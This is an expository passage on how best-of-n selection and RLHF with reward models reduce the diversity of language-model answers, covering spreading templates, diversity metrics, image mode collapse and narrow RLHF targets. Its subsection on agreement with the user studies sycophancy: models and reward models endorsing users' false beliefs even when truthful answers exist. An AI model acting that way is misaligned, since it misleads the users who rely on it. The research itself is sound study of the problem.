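Such differences can arise even between reward models with the same design and the same preference data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each copy into five reward models, again varying only the seed. At the largest size tested, 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on comparisons between replies from a helpful assistant, averaging 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

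They were much less alike in the answers they selected. This table shows how often two of these reward models chose the same winner from the same pool:

| Sample budget n | Different pretraining | Same pretraining | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 75% | 25% |
| 16 | 44% | 55% | 6% |
| 32 | 35% | 47% | 3% |

At n = 16, two reward models with different pretraining select different responses more than half the time. A developer comparing their accuracy would see no difference, but users would usually get different answers. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether those answers follow different templates, because two different answers can both be numbered lists.

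When Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models for RLHF instead of best-of-n, the language model learned to produce lists far more often than they appeared in the preference data. In the data for the helpful assistant, about 8% of answers contained a list, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers. After training, lists made up roughly half of the model's output. This happened with three of the five reward models they examined and with an ensemble that averaged the scores of all five.

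The 8% comes from the preference data, not from the model's output before training, so the two figures don't measure how much RLHF changed the model. They show that reward models can make a template far more common than it was in the data they were trained on, even when those data show no clear preference for it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads the model to produce answers unlike those in the preference data, and that all the reward models make the same mistakes on such answers. Best-of-n at a large budget also favours unusual answers, but only ones that the base model already writes. Eisenstein and colleagues did not report the share of lists under best-of-n, so it is unknown whether selection would have raised it as much.

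The direction of the drift depended on what the reward model was trained to score. Reward models trained on people's preferences between summaries roughly doubled the length of a summariser's output and made it copy longer passages from the source. Reward models trained to detect factual inconsistency made summaries shorter and led them to omit numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

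Averaging scores across an ensemble of reward models reduces errors that differ between members, but it doesn't remove a bonus that all members share. With 64 candidates on the summarisation task, the ensemble's choices beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85% for single reward models, according to the scores of a larger reward model trained on the same data.

Averaging reward models can even strengthen the bonus relative to other differences in score. In the constructed model with normal scores, if half of the variance in each reward model's scores is error specific to that model, averaging five such models removes most of this error and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.77. The bonus stays at 0.5, so it now equals 0.65 standard deviations. Although the average is a better guide to quality than any one model, it also selects the template more often.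 At n = 1,000, the template's share of the winners rises from 34% to about 45%.

Using two services with different reward models would therefore restore some variety only where the models disagree. Where both models reward the same feature, as all three models in the matched-pair test reward bold text, users would see the same template from both services.

### Agreement with the user

Stance is harder to count than bold text. The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. If one user thinks a tax cut will raise revenue and another thinks it will not, a sycophantic model agrees with both. This template is unusual because the answers share an attitude to the user but take positions as varied as the users' own. Repeated runs of one prompt, however, would converge on the same position.

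In human preference data, answers that agree with the user's views are somewhat more likely to be preferred. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the human choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. In a Bradley-Terry model, moving from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score lead of about 0.24. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, so the two effects oppose each other when the user is wrong.

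Sharma and colleagues then tested how best-of-n selection affects sycophancy. They drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, and selected among them with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, at budgets from 1 to 32. In one task, the user weakly suggested an answer to a factual question, and they measured how much the suggestion changed the accuracy of the reply. In another, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, and they measured how often the reply repeated the mistake without correcting it. Both kinds of sycophancy decreased as n increased.

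Sycophancy fell less than it could have. The researchers put a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. With this exchange added, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. Without it, the reward model favored accuracy enough to reduce sycophancy overall, but still selected agreement in some cases where a more truthful answer was available.

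In a second experiment with a much larger budget, Sharma and colleagues instructed the base model to agree with 266 common misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each, and again used the Claude 2 reward model to select one. Selection reduced sycophancy on average, but for the most convincing misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still endorsed the error. A scorer that always ranked truthful answers first would have cut that to about 25%, the cases where the pool contained no truthful answer. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available. Because the base model was instructed to be sycophantic, the experiment tests the scorer under adverse conditions and is a poor estimate of how an ordinary system behaves.

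Shapira and colleagues explain why best-of-n can either increase or decrease sycophancy overall. They used factual questions in which the user signalled a wrong belief, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then ran best-of-n with a different base model, and sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others.

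The prediction came from one set of answers and held for another, which is fairly strong evidence that the reward model's tilt drives the change. But the agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured tilt could be a preference for an encouraging style.

For diversity, the split between prompts matters more than the average. If larger budgets push responses towards agreement on some prompts and correction on others, responses to each prompt become more predictable, but the full set still contains both attitudes. If agreement scores higher on only a minority of prompts, as in this experiment, correction would become the common template. This is an inference, as Shapira and colleagues did not measure diversity across prompts.

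A trend at small budgets can also reverse at larger ones. Shapira and colleagues construct an RLHF example in which a few brilliant corrections reverse the effect of agreement's higher average score, and the same can happen with best-of-n. Suppose half the base model's answers agree with the user and score 1, while the other half correct the user. Of the corrections, 98% are clumsy and score 0, and 2% are excellent and score 10. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.2. Its share of the winners rises from 50% at n = 1 to a peak of 93% at n = 6, then falls as larger pools become more likely to contain an excellent correction. It is back to 50% at n = 69 and close to zero by n = 1,000. An experiment limited to budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would show only that agreement's share was high and still rising.

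### Opinions and stereotypes

Unlike agreement with the user, a fixed opinion stays the same for every user. A reward model that gave higher scores to one side of a political argument, or to one portrayal of a social group, would push answers towards that view. Reward models appear to have such leanings, and *Reward Model Perspectives* and similar studies have begun to examine whose opinions the scores favour.

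In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and examined five leading ones closely. One test compared scores for two continuations of a short text, one that fit a stereotype and one that contradicted it. The leading models tended to score the contradicting continuation higher for stereotypes about race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession. These tendencies nearly cancelled in the overall score, which made the models look neutral. In another test, on pronouns in sentences about occupations, the direction of the gender bias differed between models.

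Across 24 models, higher scores on the standard benchmark correlated with less stereotyping about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, so the higher-scoring models tended to favour the stereotype slightly more. Replacing a weaker scorer with a stronger one might therefore reduce one recurring stereotype in the selected answers and increase another.

These results come from pairs of prepared texts, so they don't directly measure the effect of the sample budget. The best-of-n experiments on stance measure agreement with the user, and none appears to track a political, moral or social position as n grows. In the constructed model, suppose one side of a contested question earned a bonus of 0.13 standard deviations, the value that fits the bold-text data. If the base model argued each side equally often, best-of-n selection would return the favoured side about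 60% of the time at n = 1,000 and 64% at n = 60,000. As with bold text, counting preferences in matched pairs could make the same leaning look far stronger.

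## Measuring the loss of diversity, and what has been found

Researchers who already suspect that lists or bold text are spreading can count them. To detect similarities they did not anticipate, they use general measures that compare answers by their words or by an estimate of their meaning. These measures often disagree, because two answers can be alike in one respect and different in another.

### How the measures work

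The simplest measure divides the number of different words in a set of answers by the total number of words. "Paint the kitchen before you sell" and "Paint the kitchen before you move" contain 12 words in total, 7 of them different, so the ratio is 0.58. Researchers also apply the ratio to pairs, triples and longer runs of consecutive words, as *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) does for candidates written for the same input. These runs are called n-grams, where n is the number of words in the run, not the sample budget.

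The ratio falls as texts get longer, because common words keep recurring. Kirk and colleagues therefore use an adjusted version, which divides the number of different words by the number expected if a text of the same length drew its words at random. For a vocabulary of V words and a text of C words, that expected number is

V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C).

They calculate the adjusted ratio for runs of one to five words and average the results.

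*Self-BLEU* measures overlap instead. BLEU, designed to grade translations, reflects how many of a text's runs of one to four words also appear in a reference text. Self-BLEU uses the other answers in the set as the references. The "sell" sentence shares 5 of its 6 words with the "move" sentence, 4 of its 5 pairs, 3 of its 4 triples and 2 of its 3 runs of four. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.76. Identical answers score 1 and answers with nothing in common score 0, so a high self-BLEU means low diversity.

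Published definitions of self-BLEU differ. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning* averages over pairs of answers, while *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) compares each answer with all the others together. Under the second definition, adding answers to a set tends to raise the score because each phrase can recur in more places. Comparisons under that definition are therefore fair only between sets of the same size.

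*Embedding distance* is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings should have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. Kirk and colleagues subtract the average cosine from 1 to get a diversity score. If three answers have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.5, so the diversity score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

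The *Vendi score* converts similarities into an effective number of different answers. For N answers, it starts from an N-by-N table of their similarities, divides every entry by N, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ).

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers therefore score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38. Ten answers made up of five copies each of two unrelated texts also score 2.

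Kirk and colleagues also measure diversity with a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A set of answers counts as more diverse if it contains more contradictions and fewer implications. None of these measures replaces the share of answers that use a particular template. That share is easy to interpret, though a researcher must choose the template in advance.

### Where the measures disagree

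Three invented pairs of answers show how much the results can differ. The self-BLEU figures use the pairwise definition, without the smoothing that some software adds.

| Pair of answers | Different words ÷ all words | Self-BLEU | Different messages | Share opening with "Great question!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paint the kitchen before you sell" and "A fresh coat on those walls will pay for itself" | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
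| "Paint the kitchen before you sell" and "Never paint the kitchen before you sell" | 0.54 | 0.83 | 2 | 0% |
| "Great question! Paint the kitchen before you sell" and "Great question! Inflation means that prices are rising" | 0.88 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

The word-based measures score the two answers that give the same advice as completely different and the two that give opposite advice as near-duplicates. The shared greeting doesn't affect self-BLEU because the answers have no three-word sequence in common. An embedding model would probably give the answers about paint similar embeddings and the last two very different ones, since one is about a kitchen and the other about the economy.

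Templates are especially hard to detect across many prompts. Suppose 500 answers, each 30 words long, contain 3,000 different words in total, so the ratio of different words to all words is 0.200. Putting "Great question!" at the start of every answer adds 1,000 words to the total but at most two new ones, so the ratio falls by only 6%, to 0.188, even though all the answers now open the same way.

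Diversity measures also conflict on real answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times per topic. "Time" was the least varied topic by the average similarity of each model's answers, but the second most varied by *effective rank*, which uses the same entropy formula as the Vendi score after subtracting the average answer. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions. Subtracting the average removed the shared comparison to a river and left only those differences.

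Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The effect on diversity depended on the measure. The effective rank of the pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. When a language model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the model could classify.

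Researchers disagree about how much to trust the automatic scores. Kirk and colleagues chose their scores partly because a 2021 study by Tevet and Berant had found that these matched human judgements of diversity well. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the same study as a reason for doubt. In that study, embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content, but it did worse than human raters and became less accurate when the answers did not also differ in form. Language models used to judge similarity have other problems, including a bias toward text like their own.

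### Longer answers change the scores

If words are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a text of 100 words will contain about 95 different words, a ratio of 0.95, and a text of 1,000 words will contain about 632, a ratio of 0.63. The ratio falls because the text is longer, even though the words are chosen in the same way. The adjusted ratio is 1 in both cases, but real writing uses some words far more than others, so the adjustment corrects only part of the distortion.

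Reward models often favour longer answers, so the answers that best-of-n selects may get longer as the sample budget grows. A word-based measure may then show a loss of diversity that is due entirely to length.

Diversity measures may also miss a real loss when outputs are long. Kirk and colleagues ran preliminary tests on models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in diversity between training methods. They suspect that their measures suit outputs of about a sentence and work poorly on these models' much longer replies. They also note that models trained with RLHF tend to write more, which further complicates the comparison. They therefore concentrated on summaries, and diversity in the most common uses of language models remained largely unmeasured.

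One remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. Another is to cut every answer to the same number of words, though this gives extra weight to openings, where greetings and other stock phrases are common. In a simpler check, Schaeffer and colleagues found that their reworded prompts changed the median answer length to between 0.74 and 3 times the original. The wording with the largest gain in diversity produced the shortest answers, so extra length could not have caused that gain.

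### What counts as similar depends on the baseline

Two answers to the same question share a topic, much of their vocabulary and usually a format, so they will always be somewhat similar. A similarity score of 0.8 means little without a baseline that accounts for this.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote their paper in response to a 2025 report of an "Artificial Hivemind", in which Jiang and colleagues argued that language models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended requests. Jiang's team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and described the answers as forming two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Across their wider set of prompts, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

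The baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. The median similarity for such pairs is about 0.11, and only one pair in 2,000 reaches 0.8. Any system that stays on topic, including a group of people, would look repetitive by that standard.

Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the answers from 43 of the original models and built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by having a language model label them and by clustering the embeddings.

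| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, identified by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |

The figures in the last row come from a sampling method meant to increase variety. Similarities above 0.8 are still two to three times as common there as among pairs with different ideas, so some real repetition remains. But much of the apparent sameness arises because the outputs answer the same question.

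The description of two clusters held up less well. In the original models' own answers, 90% of the metaphors for time involved a river and only 3% involved weaving, with the rest spread over many rare comparisons. One idea dominates, as Jiang and colleagues feared, but alternatives still appear. It is unknown whether people would be more varied. The comparison of time to a river is ancient, and Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small survey of human metaphors because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

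Neither team used best-of-n, so these results describe what base models do before any selection. For best-of-n, the natural baseline is the base model's answers to the same prompts. That comparison allows for the shared topic, but similarity scores still vary over a narrow range because even answers with different ideas score high. Suppose that pairs with different ideas have an average similarity of 0.7 and pairs with the same idea 0.9. If selection raises the most common idea from 50% of answers to 80%, and every other answer has an idea of its own, the chance that two answers share an idea rises from 25% to 64%, but their average similarity rises only from 0.75 to 0.83. A change of a few hundredths can therefore reflect a large change in how often answers share an idea, or it can reflect a shared style with no change in ideas.

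### Reusing one pool of candidates makes answers look uniform

Drawing pools repeatedly from one large collection, as Rakhsha and colleagues did to save computation, overstates uniformity unless the pools are much smaller than the collection. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 answers to a prompt and simulates two runs of best-of-500 by choosing 500 of them at random each time. The top answer is in both selections a quarter of the time, and then it wins both runs. It is in neither selection another quarter of the time, and the same reasoning then applies to the second-best answer, and so on. The chance that both runs have the same winner is

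1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

With real runs on long answers, the chance of getting the same text twice is practically zero.

If each simulated run uses a fraction q of a large pool, the chance that two runs share a winner is q/(2 − q). This is about 5% when each run uses a tenth of the pool and 0.5% when it uses a hundredth. In 16 runs that each use half the pool, only four or five different answers would win on average. The error grows with the sample budget n because larger runs use more of the same pool, so a graph made this way would show diversity falling as n rises even if it were constant.

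Dividing the collection into non-overlapping blocks avoids the problem, because the winner of each block is then an ordinary best-of-n answer, independent of the others. Two blocks per prompt are enough to estimate the average similarity between runs if the researcher averages over many prompts. Measuring cross-prompt diversity takes only one block per prompt, since it compares only answers to different prompts.

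### Measurements on selected text

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity across prompts by taking one summary of each of 500 Reddit posts. Their base model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on example summaries. With n = 16, the selected summaries were at least as varied as the base model's in word sequences and embedding distance. A third measure, based on contradictions, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries from a model trained with RLHF were slightly less varied than the base model's on the first two measures.

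A less prominent experiment in the same paper used n = 64. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of another language model, OPT, and again measured cross-prompt diversity. Each cell gives the score for the base model and then for best-of-64:

| Parameters | Distinct word sequences | Embedding distance | Contradiction measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.73, 0.72 | 0.35, 0.32 |
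| 350 million | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.38, 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.36, 0.27 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.28, 0.27 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.32, 0.30 |

Kirk and colleagues say the OPT results follow the same trends as the LLaMA ones, but with OPT, best-of-n is less diverse than the base model in all 15 comparisons. At the largest model size, it is also less diverse than RLHF, which matches the base model on all three measures. The falls are small, and all 15 comparisons come from the same dataset, so they are much weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be.

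It is also unclear whether selection caused the fall. The reward models built on the two smallest OPT models predicted human preferences only about half the time, no better than guessing, yet diversity also fell when they were used. But scores that don't track quality can still make the selected outputs more alike if they are consistent, for example if they depend on length.

Another possible cause is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Kirk and colleagues give a temperature of 0.7 for best-of-n candidates and 1 for the diversity tests. If the selected summaries were sampled at 0.7 and the base model's at 1, the candidates were already less varied before selection. A run with n = 1 at the lower temperature would separate the effect of temperature from that of selection. The same difference would make the LLaMA result more impressive, because best-of-16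 outputs would have been about as diverse as the base model's despite the lower temperature.

The two experiments also used different base models and reward models, so the change from no loss at n = 16 to a small loss at n = 64 does not establish a trend. Kirk and colleagues tabulate per-prompt diversity, which theory suggests is more vulnerable, only for RLHF and the base model.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* measures diversity at n = 2 as the plain ratio of distinct words to total words across a whole dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio rose by about 3% under both watermarking methods tested. With Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, it fell by 6% under one method and 4% under the other. The paper concludes from these results that there is no systematic loss of diversity.

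A modest difference in answer length could account for all four changes. In large collections of text, the number of different words typically grows roughly as the total number of words raised to the power 0.6. If that holds here, selected answers that were 8% shorter would produce the largest rise, and answers 16% longer would produce the largest fall, which was 6%. Having "Great question!" in every answer, as in the earlier example, would cause about the same fall, so the ratio cannot show whether a template has spread.

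The paper suggests that the watermark supplies some of the variety, because it pushes the model towards different words in different answers. An ordinary system would not have this effect. Best-of-2 also applies very little selection pressure, since a template that appears in half of the base model's answers could appear in at most three-quarters of the winners.

### Collapse in generated images

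The clearest report of diversity falling as the search grows comes from image generation. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* used a diffusion model to generate images of categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and applied best-of-n using a classifier's score for the requested category. It tracked the results with two common measures that respond very differently to a loss of diversity.

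The *Inception Score* is high when an image classifier called Inception assigns each image confidently to one category and the images as a whole cover many categories. It is the exponential of the average KL divergence between the category probabilities for one image and the average probabilities for the whole set. With 1,000 equally common categories, the maximum is 1,000. In this experiment the researchers requested each category, which guaranteed the variety of categories. The score does not measure variety within a category, so a system that returned one perfect image per category, such as the same goldfish for every goldfish request, would reach the maximum.

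The *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. It takes numerical features of both sets from the Inception network, fits a normal distribution to each set and measures the distance between the two. For a single feature, that distance is

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

If the real images have a standard deviation of 1 and the generated ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is 0.25. FID can therefore get worse when the generated images lose variety, even if each one is excellent.

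As the researchers used more computation for best-of-n, the Inception Score improved, but the variance of the selected images fell substantially. With enough computation this became mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. The researchers attribute it partly to the classifiers, which score each image separately and don't measure how varied the set is. When they instead picked images so that the statistics of the whole set matched those of real photographs, FID improved as the search grew. A selection rule that takes the whole set into account can therefore avoid reducing variety, even when the pool is large.

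They also blame the fact that best-of-n searches the whole space of starting noises, so it can quickly find whatever the classifier overrates. Their alternative, a local search, begins with one random noise, tries small variations on it, keeps the best and repeats. Because each search stays near its own starting point, separate searches tend to end in different places. Local search somewhat reduced the loss of variety while the Inception Score kept rising.

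Local search may preserve variety partly because it optimises less effectively. In a later test on written prompts, with a search budget equal to about 96 full images per prompt, a separate language model rated the images out of 100. Best-of-n raised the average rating from 84.3 to 88.2, while the two local methods reached 87.3 and 86.8.

These results show that best-of-n can make a real generator's output collapse, which the text experiments have not shown. But a classifier used to select goldfish images gives its highest scores to those that look unmistakably like goldfish, so it may favour typical images over unusual ones more strongly than a reward model trained on human preferences between answers would favour typical answers.

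*Flash-BoN* measures diversity among the candidates before selection. It produces many rough drafts of an image by skipping parts of the computation, picks the most promising and finishes only that one. Its gains in quality correlate with the increase in candidate diversity (coefficient 0.75), which makes sense because a varied pool is more likely to contain something exceptional. This correlation does not measure how varied the finished images are from one run to the next.

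*Flash-BoN* also provides rare data on tied scores. Its initial scorer rated drafts in whole numbers from 1 to 10. At least two drafts tied for the top score on more than 80% of prompts, and 20 or more tied on about 30%. Choosing randomly among so many would preserve much of the variety in the top group. The method instead compares the leading drafts in pairs to pick a single winner, which should improve quality but removes this protection for variety.

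### A direct test at large sample budgets

The measurements of general text diversity stop at n = 64, and neither text study measures the same system at several values of n. Zhang and colleagues go up to 256, but count only bold text and lists. An experiment that measured the diversity of one system's selected answers from n = 1 into the thousands would fill this gap. Most of its compute would go to generating the candidates.

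Suppose a researcher generates 8,192 answers to each of 500 prompts, about 4.1 million in all, and divides them into separate pools:

| Sample budget n | Separate pools per prompt |
|---|---|
| 16 | 512 |
| 64 | 128 |
| 256 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 2 |

Pools of the same size share no answers, so their winners are independent at every budget. Two pools per prompt at n = 4,096 give 500 pairs of winners. If the similarity between two winners has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average similarity is about 0.0045, which is small enough to detect a change of 0.02.

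Several reward models could score the same answers, with no need to generate new text for each model. That would show whether diversity falls under all of them and whether they converge on the same kinds of answer. The prompts should include both open-ended requests and questions with one correct answer, where uniformity is welcome. In addition to the automatic measures, people should sort a sample of the winners by idea, format and stance. They could also judge whether the answers that selection removed were any good.

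Two artificial scorers would guard against the errors described above. One would assign scores at random, which should leave diversity unchanged at every budget, so any fall would point to a mistake such as overlapping pools or mismatched temperatures. The other would reward only length, to show how much each diversity measure changes when selection deliberately targets length alone.

The experiment should also use at least two base models, including one never tuned on human preferences, to test whether variety rises before it falls, as it did in the example with the dull answer.

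## How narrowing by selection differs from narrowing by RLHF

Best-of-n and RLHF both start from the base model's answers and make the higher-scoring ones more common. If they move equally far from the base model, mathematically they should cause broadly similar narrowing, but developers often push RLHF much further. RLHF also changes the model's weights, so it affects every later prompt.

### Scores and ranks

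With a KL penalty of strength τ, perfect RLHF training would give each answer a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(score / τ).

This is the *target distribution* of RLHF. Best-of-n instead multiplies the base probability by about n·F^(n−1), where F is the answer's score quantile. RLHF therefore depends on how much scores differ, while best-of-n depends only on their order.

If the base model gives two answers equally often, best-of-n selection with n = 1,000 picks one at the 99.99th percentile of score about 2.5 times as often as one at the 99.9th, however far apart their scores are. Under RLHF, the ratio is exp(score difference / τ), which has no upper limit.

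A fair comparison requires both methods to have the same KL divergence from the base model. Suppose the base model's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying that distribution by exp(score / τ) and renormalizing shifts its mean to 1/τ without changing its width, and the KL divergence is 1/(2τ²). RLHF matches the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000 when τ is about 0.29.

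| | Best-of-1,000 | RLHF target with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Answers scoring below 2.44 | 0.06% | 16% |
| Answers scoring above 4.44 | 0.5% | 16% |

Best-of-n almost never returns a low-scoring answer, but it also rarely returns one with an extremely high score. The base model scores above 4.44 only about once in 220,000 draws, so few pools of 1,000 contain such an answer. By contrast, one in six answers from the RLHF target scores above 4.44.

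Best-of-n and RLHF make templates more common to a similar extent. If a template adds a fixed bonus b to the score, RLHF multiplies its odds by exp(b/τ), whatever the shape of the score distribution. In the earlier constructed model, where a tenth of the base model's answers use a template worth 0.5 points, best-of-1,000 raises the template's share to 34%, and RLHF with the same KL raises it to 37%. With exponential scores, the share levels off at about 15% under both methods. With a ceiling on scores, both methods use the template almost every time.

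The two methods differ more when the spread of scores varies between prompts. RLHF normally uses one value of τ for all prompts, so it multiplies the template's odds by the same amount on each. Under best-of-n, the effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to the other score differences on the same prompt. If the standard deviation of the scores falls from 1 to 0.25 because the answers are about equally good, the RLHF target still uses the template 37% of the time, but best-of-1,000 uses it 99% of the time. If the standard deviation rises to 2, best-of-1,000 uses it only about 20% of the time. Selection may therefore increase a template's use most on requests with many equally good answers.

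### How nearly best-of-n solves the RLHF problem

Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is exactly the RLHF solution for a different reward. If no scores tie, that reward is log F and the penalty strength is τ = 1/(n − 1), since exp((n − 1) × log F) = F^(n−1). A larger sample budget therefore acts like a weaker penalty.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the distribution most likely to beat a fresh answer from the base model at a given KL divergence from that model. This distribution multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(c·F), where F is the fraction of base-model answers ranked below it and the permitted KL sets c. Best-of-n uses a factor proportional to F^(n−1) instead. Near the top of the ranking, log F is almost equal to F − 1, so F^(n−1) has nearly the same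 shape as exp((n − 1)·F).

Best-of-n falls short of this optimum by less than one percentage point in win rate. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-2 beats a fresh answer 66.7% of the time and the optimum about 67.6%. The two methods differ more in how often they produce poor answers. Best-of-2 almost eliminates the very worst answers, while the optimum keeps them at about a quarter of their base probability.

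This near-equality applies to a reward based on rank. Developers usually train on the scores themselves, so an outstanding score can have a much larger effect in RLHF than in selection. Two models can also have the same win rate and KL divergence but write very differently. Gui and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. At settings with comparable win rates, DPO nearly doubled the average answer length, and the estimated KL did not reflect this change well.

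*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n and the ideal RLHF solution become more similar as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the model chooses each word independently of the words before it, and that the score is a sum of separate contributions from each word. Neither assumption holds for real language models and reward models, so the proof does not settle how similar the outputs of the two methods would be in practice.

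### Targets that are narrow by design

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that common RLHF settings specify a narrow target, so diversity falls even when training works perfectly. Researchers often blame the loss on imperfect training instead. If two answers are equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by 0.1, a KL penalty weight of τ = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10^43 times as likely in the target. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a difference of 0.1 means that raters would prefer that answer only 52.5% of the time.

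Best-of-1,001 also corresponds to τ = 0.001, but for the reward log F. A difference of 0.1 in log F separates the top answer from one near the 90th percentile. Selection at that budget therefore almost never returns an answer that a tenth of the base model's draws would beat, but it can still return many different answers from the top 0.1%. A weakly penalised RLHF target can concentrate on one of those answers because it scores only slightly higher than the others.

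When the higher-scoring of two answers is also the rarer one, the penalty strength τ determines which the target favours. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with scores of 0.75 and 1.0, where the lower-scoring answer is about 6.7 times as common in the starting model. The two become equally likely at τ = 0.13, and the target favours the higher-scoring answer below that value and the more common one above it.

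If two answers have equal scores, the RLHF formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the starting model for any τ. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. If both correct answers score 1 and the wrong one scores 0, A remains three times as common as B in the RLHF target. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking also preserves the ratio exactly.

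Actual training can make the narrowing worse. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally if they were correctly formatted. They trained it with several penalty strengths and random seeds, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Best-of-n with the same rewards and random tie-breaking would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s at every sample budget.

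Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can happen. They study idealised training that continuously adjusts the probabilities to raise the average reward. The ratio of two answers then changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A·a_A − p_B·a_B,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. In the example with two correct answers, the average reward starts at 0.4, so a is 0.6 for both. The rate is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12. Answer A pulls ahead only because the model already gives it more often, and the advantage feeds on itself.

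Following this equation until wrong answers fall to 1%, and choosing the sample budget that gives the same error rate, produces these shares:

| | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Best-of-9, ties broken at random | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Idealised training without a KL penalty | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Selection and training remove the same number of errors, but training also removes most of answer B. Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty only opposes this drift. The ideal target with a penalty still has the original 3-to-1 ratio, so a strong enough penalty should eventually restore it. The collapse in the random-number experiment shows that real runs with common settings may not restore the ratio.

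### What training adds

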